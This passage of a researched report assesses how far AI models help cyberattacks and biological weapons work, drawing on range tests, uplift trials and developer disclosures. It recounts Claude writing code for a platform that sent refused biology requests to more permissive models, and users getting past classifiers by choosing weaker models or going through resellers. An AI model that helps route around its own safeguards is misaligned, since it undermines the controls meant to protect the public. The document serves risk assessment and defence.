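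AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. But it calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

Detection is probably the most important gap. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested earlier models on ranges where the machines had some defences. The models could sometimes get past these defences, but they left warning signs, missed less obvious ways in and did much better on some runs than on others. The finding that results varied between runs now looks out of date, since the two Astra models solved Zero Energy in all 23 completed attempts. Zero Energy could not show whether they also left fewer warning signs.

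### Speed, access and new abilities

The evidence is strongest that AI lets skilled attackers work faster and at lower cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a median of $168 per success, far less than a human specialist would for the same 15 hours, and an attacker can run many copies at once. Epoch reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks claims frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Better exploit development also helps skilled attackers, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from checking false alarms by hand. Real cases are consistent with this, including the thefts in which suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took data from dozens of companies in a day and a half.

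The evidence that AI gives unskilled people access to serious attacks is weaker, though it has grown. A person using a model that can take over a network without human help needs little expertise, at least once the model is running. But AISI's staff gave the model tools and network access and had its safeguards switched off. A novice would have to arrange all of that alone, choose a target, stay hidden and profit from the attack. These tests also don't compare novices who have AI with novices who have only ordinary hacking software, so they can't directly measure how much AI helps. The best evidence is still individual cases, such as the hacker in Argentina who gave an agent only basic instructions. However, a person directed every step in several of the most serious operations that Anthropic described.

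OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability comes close to describing abilities that nobody had before. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI says the Zero Energy results support it. GPT-6 Astra has also found real zero-days, including some in a widely used database system and in mobile devices, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

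These results are impressive, but elite human hackers also find zero-days and invent new attacks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as the best security researchers, but the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. According to Martin, Richard Horne of the NCSC likewise said in November that the danger did not come from AI inventing new ways to attack. The change seems to be that anyone with enough access and money could have the equivalent of an elite team working around the clock, which may be just as bad for a victim as a new kind of attack.

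### Official forecasts

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as quoted by Martin. That sentence conveys urgency but gives no probability, and it would be hard to judge later whether it had come true.

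In its annual review, published on November 3, the NCSC rates it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. It gives the same rating to China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in their cyber operations by then. On the scale that British intelligence analysts normally use, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80–90%. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency also named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thought it highly likely that China intended to.

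These forecasts predict that attackers will use AI, not how much damage they will do. A ransomware attack on one water company would fulfil the infrastructure forecast if the malware used AI, even if ordinary malware would have done as much harm. States do not need AI to attack infrastructure. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people had it worked.

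When the NCSC published the review, experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, and most successful attacks relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and tricking people. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools or unable to get the best models, or they may have had little need for them because the old methods still worked. Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in exploitation, which fits slow adoption somewhat better, though the attackers were still using familiar weaknesses.

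After Zero Energy, the NCSC went further, telling organisations in its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI changes their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. Those that don't meet the government's basic security standards are the most vulnerable. The NCSC added that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that victims could probably detect such attacks. It also thinks open models will likely reach comparable ability during 2027.

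This judgement is cautious, because it gives no size for the "proportion" and concerns what models could do rather than what people will do with them. But it is striking from an agency whose own experts had reviewed the range's design, and it implies that many companies now depend on attackers not having access to the best models.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

One argument that AI favours attackers is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. Many organisations run old software that its makers no longer fix. Even where a fix exists, organisations may take weeks to install it because a bad update can break something important, which attackers don't have to worry about. Better exploit development makes that delay more dangerous. Epoch thinks that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to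 install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The NCSC now recommends installing them within hours on systems connected to the internet.

Models may also be better at attacking than at defending. In a benchmark by the security company Simbian, reported by SecurityBrief, current models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. One likely reason is that the success of a break-in is easy to check, whereas defending requires picking out a few suspicious events from an enormous amount of normal activity. This is only modest evidence, because Simbian probably has a commercial interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

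The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. They can also use the same models to find their own flaws before anyone else does. AISI tried this for two weeks on a copy of its research platform and found several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. A British government project called DROMOS, planned as a four-week trial, expanded into live government systems and found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical.

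Defenders could also benefit because software contains a limited number of flaws. If they find and fix most of the serious ones, attackers will have fewer left to exploit, however good their models are. The curl result supports this, since a very capable model found almost nothing in code that people and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. But few programs have been searched as thoroughly as curl, programmers keep adding new flaws, and each stronger model may find some that the last one missed. For example, GPT-6 Astra found zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had not.

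These arguments are easier to reconcile if they apply to different periods. Attackers probably have the advantage for the next year or two, because finding a flaw now takes much less time than repairing it everywhere. Defenders could regain it once they have cleared the backlog of old flaws and are using AI to check new software before releasing it. The NCSC says that defenders' advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. Nobody knows how long the change will take, and it won't reach everyone at once. A bank or a government department can afford engineers to run these models and act on what they find. A small hospital with unsupported software and one overworked technician may remain an easy target long after the average organisation has become safer.

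## Is anyone known to be seeking biological weapons with the help of AI?

There is much less evidence of AI misuse for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Some states probably have biological weapons programmes, and a few groups have tried to use biological agents, but no public case seems to prove that anyone has used AI to seek such a weapon. The closest cases are five that Anthropic published in September 2026. In these, scientists, most of them linked to state institutions, used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

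### State programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It had 189 members as of December 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). But it has no independent inspection body, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Members have promised to exchange information about their biological activities every year, and in 2024 over 110 of the then 186 members did so.

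Without inspections, public claims about secret programmes come mostly from governments that cite their own intelligence. In April 2025 the US State Department (2025) published its assessments of four countries:

- Russia has an offensive programme. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that it can produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes.
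- North Korea has a dedicated national programme. It has had some capability since at least the 1960s and has not submitted an annual declaration since 1990.
- Iran has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and could turn legitimate medical research to that use if its leaders asked. The department does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open.
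- China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. The department cannot tell whether China ever eliminated it, and is concerned about Chinese military research on toxins.

The State Department mentions AI only in its assessment of China, which it thinks "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools for work with weapons applications. The department does not claim that China has done so. Even the claim about capability is weak, because almost any country with biologists and internet access could do the same.

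These assessments deserve some weight because the department can draw on classified intelligence and doesn't seem to condemn every rival equally. It uses much firmer language about Russia and North Korea than about Iran and China. But American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 invasion. China says it has always supported a complete ban.

Russia in turn accuses Ukraine of violating the convention. RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* describes documents that the US director of national intelligence released in 2026 on American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories abroad. Russia's military called the documents further proof, according to Maria Feshchuk of the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). Funding for such laboratories is poor evidence of a weapons programme, since doctors and vets also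 need laboratories that can study dangerous diseases.

### Groups and individuals

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the standard example of a group that tried to use biological weapons and failed. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people in and around Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money, its own laboratories and several members with scientific training, but as far as anyone knows its biological attacks killed nobody. The cult then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

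People draw two compatible lessons from Aum. The first is that biological weapons are hard to make, even for a rich and determined group, because the work takes practical skill that money and textbooks don't supply. The second is that the cult made mistakes that a group with better advice might have avoided. People who stress the second lesson will worry more about AI, because it could provide that advice. Only tests of the models can show how good the advice would be.

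One group that succeeded was the Rajneeshee movement, a religious community in Oregon. In September 1984 its members contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The attack needed little sophistication, and it did limited harm because the group chose a common cause of food poisoning. It shows that a small group can carry out a biological attack, but it is weak evidence about whether one could cause a catastrophe.

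Individuals have also sought toxins, which are poisons made by living things that can kill but don't spread from person to person. A court sentenced an Arkansas man to eight years in prison for possessing one, according to *Winslow Man Sentenced to 8 years in Federal Prison* (US Attorney's Office, Western District of Arkansas). The investigation began in January 2024 with an anonymous tip that he was making the toxin and might have poisoned a relative. So the wish to use biological weapons does not depend on AI, although it seems to be rare outside governments.

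### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its products for biological weapons development. Its five cases involve working scientists who hid their location, their purpose or both. The help they received varied a great deal:

| Who used Claude | What help Claude gave | Whether the classifier blocked it |
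|---|---|---|
| Researchers using an unauthorised platform, many with links to civilian or military institutions | None with the grant application that first caught Anthropic's attention, but later some editing of research write-ups | Yes for the application, no for the later editing |
| A researcher planning experiments on a dangerous pathogen | Several weeks of help with study design, data analysis and writing | Yes on stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones |
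| A reseller's customer applying for a grant for work at a state-associated laboratory | A complete draft in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design | No |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme, studying compounds that could become medicines or poisons | Help in building a database and design software | Mostly no |
| A researcher working on several projects for a national programme | Help with the research and with quarterly progress reports | Mostly no |

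In the first case, in May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer its service. The platform's developer knew that the researchers disliked being refused, and had built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

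Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start, and Claude wrote much of the code for that change. The research continued, and Claude edited some of the resulting documents.

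The refusals therefore kept Claude from helping with the blocked application. They may also have hindered the researchers if the other models gave worse answers, but nobody outside the platform knows how useful those answers were. There is no sign that the refusals or the ban stopped the research.

In the second, more encouraging case, a researcher in another unsupported country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments that Anthropic considers potentially very dangerous. All the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work. The research was at an early stage, but the researcher's group probably already had samples of the pathogen.

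Anthropic describes the help as "primarily clerical" and estimates that a stronger model would have given much more. That is plausible, because these models could not do expert-level biology. But "clerical" seems to understate help that included designing studies and prioritising experiments. The estimate also covers only what Claude contributed. The account does not rule out that the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model, as the platform in the first case did.

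In the third case, the researcher used Opus 5, a far more capable model, and the classifier did not intervene. The researcher reached the model through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated people, who together sent tens of thousands of messages within days. The proposed research was dual use, but its stated focus was not on making anything more dangerous. Blocking every such application would be hard to justify, since medical researchers write similar ones. An hour of the model's help with a grant application also saves a scientist time without necessarily letting them do anything new in the laboratory.

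The classifier let most of the work in the last two cases through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds that might become useful drugs. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also have stopped many people trying to develop painkillers.

### What the cases leave open

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It regards the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls. It says the cases do not show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. To protect the scientists, it withholds their names, institutions and countries, along with the exact agents and techniques. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the company's interpretation. A virologist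 who knew the laboratory might recognise a routine vaccine project, or might be more alarmed than Anthropic is.

Some commentators made stronger claims than the company. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, reviewed the findings before publication and called the people involved "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also describes scientists using the models "to develop biological weapons". Weber may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish that he is.

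The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence of weapons work than it first appears. Anyone in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whatever their purpose. In the last two cases, Anthropic said it banned the users for breaking its rules on location. The researcher in the fifth case did something more suspicious, telling Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports. This could be an attempt to conceal weapons work, but scientists also keep unpublished projects vague so that competitors cannot copy them.

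The five published cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential. A scientist at one of these institutions who uses Claude is therefore much more likely to be doing normal research than work like that in the published cases.

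### Why intent is hard to infer

A scientist developing a vaccine and someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous may read the same papers, run some of the same experiments and ask an AI model the same questions. The Biological Weapons Convention allows members to keep dangerous agents only for protective or other peaceful uses, in types and quantities that those uses justify, so the same sample can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

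A researcher's institution offers some evidence of their intent, but it can mislead. Armed forces have legitimate reasons to study disease, such as protecting soldiers, and the US Army has a medical research institute for dangerous infections. Governments with intelligence agencies, like AI companies, can also struggle to tell legitimate research from weapons work. The US State Department says it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's public health research, drug production and biodefence from work the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits.

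Asking the scientists might not reveal whether their research is for a weapon either. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Someone could therefore honestly describe their research to Claude and still be contributing to a weapon.

Anthropic also argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because a skilled user would make the same request look innocent. This is probably true, but it is risky for investigators to rely on it. If they count admissions of bad intent against a user and treat innocent explanations as possible deception, nothing the user writes can clear them. Investigators need evidence from outside the conversation, such as who pays for the research, who receives the results, and whether anyone is working on ways to spread the agent. AI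 companies will often see little of this evidence.

### A toxin plot in India

Police evidence can establish intent better than a chat log because it can include seized materials and messages between suspects. The closest case to a terrorist seeking a biological weapon with AI is probably one in India. Police arrested a doctor and two other men in November 2025, and in May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged them over an alleged plot, linked to the Islamic State group, to poison large numbers of people in public places with a biological toxin. The agency alleges that the doctor turned his home in Hyderabad into a secret laboratory, according to ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bioterror plot* (2026).

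These are allegations, and the agency's published account of the charges does not mention AI. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a private company's assessment that the doctor had used ordinary search engines and at least one public AI chatbot to research materials and suppliers. The claim about AI rests on that one assessment for now, though a court may eventually test it.

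Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the chatbot helped him much, since he was also using search engines for the same purpose. Investigators concluded that he had not managed to make the toxin before his arrest. This fits the toxin's record before chatbots existed. Alexe reports that it has been involved in more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, generally because the people involved could make only crude, impure versions.

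## How far could AI help someone make a biological weapon?

On some tests, AI models answer practical questions about biology better than most specialists, but it is much less clear how far this would help someone make a weapon. The largest laboratory trial found that AI gave beginners no clear benefit, but it used models from the summer of 2025. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained scientists, who may have more to gain from it.

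### Four barriers

To make and use a biological weapon, someone would need knowledge, hands-on laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and the ability to produce enough of the agent and release it. Failing at any one of these can stop an attack.

A language model helps most directly with knowledge, because it can find and explain published research and suggest why an experiment went wrong. It can also give advice about laboratory skills, obtaining materials and equipment, and production and release, but advice doesn't supply a laboratory, and some suppliers check their customers and orders. Researchers can't safely test production and release, so most of the evidence is about knowledge and skill.

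The main dispute is over how much hands-on skill a written answer can convey. Biologists call such skill "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that people learn by experience and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Inexperience is a weak barrier if an attacker needs only the basic techniques, but if the attacker also needs expert judgement, the strength of the barrier depends largely on whether a model can supply that judgement.

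### Attack plans on paper

The first studies tested whether AI helped people plan an attack. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from 2023, which RAND did not name. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model.

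OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 users scored 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

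We can learn little about present risk from these studies, because the models were far weaker than today's and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The studies are still a useful baseline, showing that in 2023 AI's help with planning was too small for studies of this size to detect.

### Tests of knowledge

By 2025 the models had improved enough to outscore specialists on a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many of them with images. Each question offers several statements, and a correct answer has to pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones, so even experts score low. Virologists got about 22% right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 got about 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites this result as one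 reason for running a laboratory trial. A year later Claude Mythos Preview reached 57%, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, which is the developer's report on its abilities and risks.

A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner can get it out of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. They used either the internet alone or the internet plus models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

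AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show that the novices had become better virologists than the experts.

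*Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, points out that people who get 17% of answers right are still not very competent. This is a fair objection to the headline, although 17% on tests this hard shows more competence than 17% on an ordinary exam.

The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. So some participants either didn't ask for information the model could have given them or didn't trust its answer. AI also made no measurable difference on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone had already received the key research paper, which suggests that much of AI's value on the other tasks came from finding the right information. Mistakes in running the virology task make its result weaker evidence than the others.

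### Novices in the laboratory

Two studies have tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work with real equipment. The smaller one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States could make harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had laboratory experience. Three of the five who used ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

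After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but the individual results it describes add up to only two. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people could have produced the whole difference. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say the results are consistent with AI helping.

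Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which of the available materials to use.

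Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off, and another 76 to use only the internet. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on the less demanding measures. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. From the combined results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend.

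The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

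The trial also left out some of the work an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But five people completed the core tasks without AI, so inexperience stopped most beginners but not all.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Experts write most test questions and include the details a model needs to answer well. Beginners may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a demonstration than to learn from text. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, ChatGPT repeatedly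 gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

Laboratory work also consists of many steps that all have to succeed. If a project has six steps and a beginner has a 60% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all six is about 5%. If AI raises the chance at one step to 95%, the overall chance rises only to about 7%, even though the model would do very well in a test of that step. But if AI raises the chance at every step to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 26%. A model that is moderately useful at every step could therefore matter more than one that excels at a single step.

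Bad advice explains part of the Active Site result too. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They focused on one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method by analysing data on a computer, which takes no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

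They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeated the trial now. It doesn't show how much larger the effect would be, because better advice wouldn't make the manual work any easier.

Newer tests suggest that models are still weaker in judgement than in knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting past experiments, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist could supply that hint but a beginner usually could not, so the same model may help the scientist more.

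Other tests are less reassuring. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), eight leading models matched or exceeded human experts at practical molecular biology tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. These tasks have clear goals, which scientists often lack when deciding which experiment to do next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary laboratory work.

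### What developers say about their latest models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for a model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests by outside experts and two Anthropic trials in which people used the model to write plans, one on virology and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. In the virology trial, plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5 (*Section 2*). The older Opus model did better than the newer one, which suggests that chance affected the scores. Nobody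 produced a complete plan.

In the catastrophic scenario, the graders found no plan that was both much better because of AI and likely to succeed. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, lists the weaknesses that kept Mythos Preview below CB-2. The model tended to overcomplicate plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

Anthropic became less confident over the following months. In June 2026, it put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic rated Opus 5 as CB-1 in July and gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating in September "with some uncertainty". It judged that Mythos 5.1 still could not replace rare experts.

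A model needs much less capability to help an expert than to replace one. Even a model that makes mistakes may save an expert months of work if the expert can catch them. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says the evidence for current models is no longer certain and it cannot give the same assurance about them.

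It is uncertain how far AI could help someone make a biological weapon, partly because the help is hard to measure. When a model fails simple tests, a developer can be fairly sure that it would not help an expert much. Once it passes them, the developer has to judge how much its remaining mistakes would slow an expert down, and no standard test measures that. A laboratory trial would give better evidence, but it takes months, and a newer model may be released before the trial ends.

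OpenAI was similarly cautious in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's faster Instant models to receive that rating, according to the news site Tokenfeed. Such a rating can show that a developer is unable to rule out a danger, but it is weaker evidence that the danger exists.

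In November 2026, another AI developer, Reflection, reached the more reassuring conclusion that neither its new model, Beam, nor the rival Kimi K3 gives novices material help. In the study, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 novices wrote plans with one of the two models. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the study was small, one unusual result affected the averages, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The study is better suited to the narrower question of whether Beam adds much risk beyond Kimi K3, but even there 20 people could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference.

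### Biological design models

Unlike chatbots, which learn mainly from text, biological design models learn from data such as protein and genome sequences. They can predict what a molecule will do or propose a new one, and scientists use them to develop drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes. In principle, someone could also use them to look for a more harmful toxin or to change the properties of a virus, which makes them relevant to weapons that don't yet exist.

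MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts a well-known demonstration involving chemicals. Researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model, and in six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The researchers did not make the molecules, and a list of candidates is of limited use to someone who can't make and test them.

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that existing AI tools for biology could help design relatively simple things, such as toxins, but not an entirely new virus. Researchers lacked the data to train a model for that, and anyone with a design would still have to make the physical agent. The Academies recommended watching for new datasets that might make such a model possible.

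In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. They started from a small and very well-studied virus, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans and other animals out of the training data. The result shows that AI can design a simple working virus, but it doesn't show that anyone could use AI to design one that causes disease in people.

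For now, specialists are the most likely people to misuse these models, because a user needs to know what to ask for, which results to believe and how to test them, and most designs fail. This barrier may be falling because general-purpose models are learning to do some of the specialist's work. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of a group of skilled American specialists at predicting the effects of biological sequences, and nearly matched the best of them. Researchers have also begun to measure how well language models operate protein design tools, using a benchmark described in *BioTIER* (2026).

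A novice using an AI assistant would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it, both of which a state programme would already have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that states may gain relatively less from AI because they can already do so much, but that even a modest gain could matter more when they combine it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

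### How serious is the risk now?

People who consider the risk serious now point to the models' rapid progress and to how many people already have basic laboratory skills. Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biology. Many people therefore wouldn't start as beginners. But most of them learned from teachers, so these figures don't show that a beginner could learn the same skills alone with a chatbot.

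Some also cite cases in which Anthropic caught scientists using Claude for potentially dangerous research. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says these cases left her "very, very worried". The cases are evidence that working scientists want AI's help, but weaker evidence that this help made anything dangerous possible.

Those who think the risk is overstated can cite the Active Site trial and the poor record of groups that tried to make biological weapons. They can also point out that developers' warnings rest largely on written plans and expert opinion, and that a model can score well on both without helping anyone in a laboratory. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider current protective measures sufficient.

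The two sides are often talking about different people. For complete beginners, the sceptics have the better evidence so far, although it covers models more than a year old. For people with some training, there is little evidence either way, but there are good reasons to expect AI to help them more than beginners, because they already know the basic techniques, can ask better questions and can recognise bad answers. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5's suggestions had made one routine laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient when scientists carried them out. That research used a harmless system, but it shows that a model can improve skilled laboratory work.

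The most useful next study would repeat the Active Site trial with current models and include people who have some laboratory experience. Its results might change opinions less than expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is presumably because an attacker would still need materials, a way to release the agent and the wish to do it.

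## How well do a developer's safeguards stop misuse of its own models?

Safeguards on closed models can block openly harmful requests, and they can block nearly everything in a sensitive field if the developer accepts that customers will be annoyed. They are much worse at stopping someone whose request looks like legitimate work, so OpenAI and Anthropic combine several measures, including refusals built into the model and checks on who the user is.

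### Trained refusals

Refusals are trained into the model itself. The developer rewards the model for declining some requests and helping with others, and the model learns to extend the distinction to requests it hasn't seen before. It can base its decision only on the conversation and any files or systems the user has connected. It usually can't check who the user is or whether a company has agreed to let someone test its network.

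When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on requests tied to advanced security work, the model responded to only 1.5% of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A version for vetted defenders, which lacks the usual separate cyber guardrails, responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specially for security work, responded to 95%. The small difference between the first two figures suggests that the model's own training, rather than the guardrails, accounted for most of the refusals.

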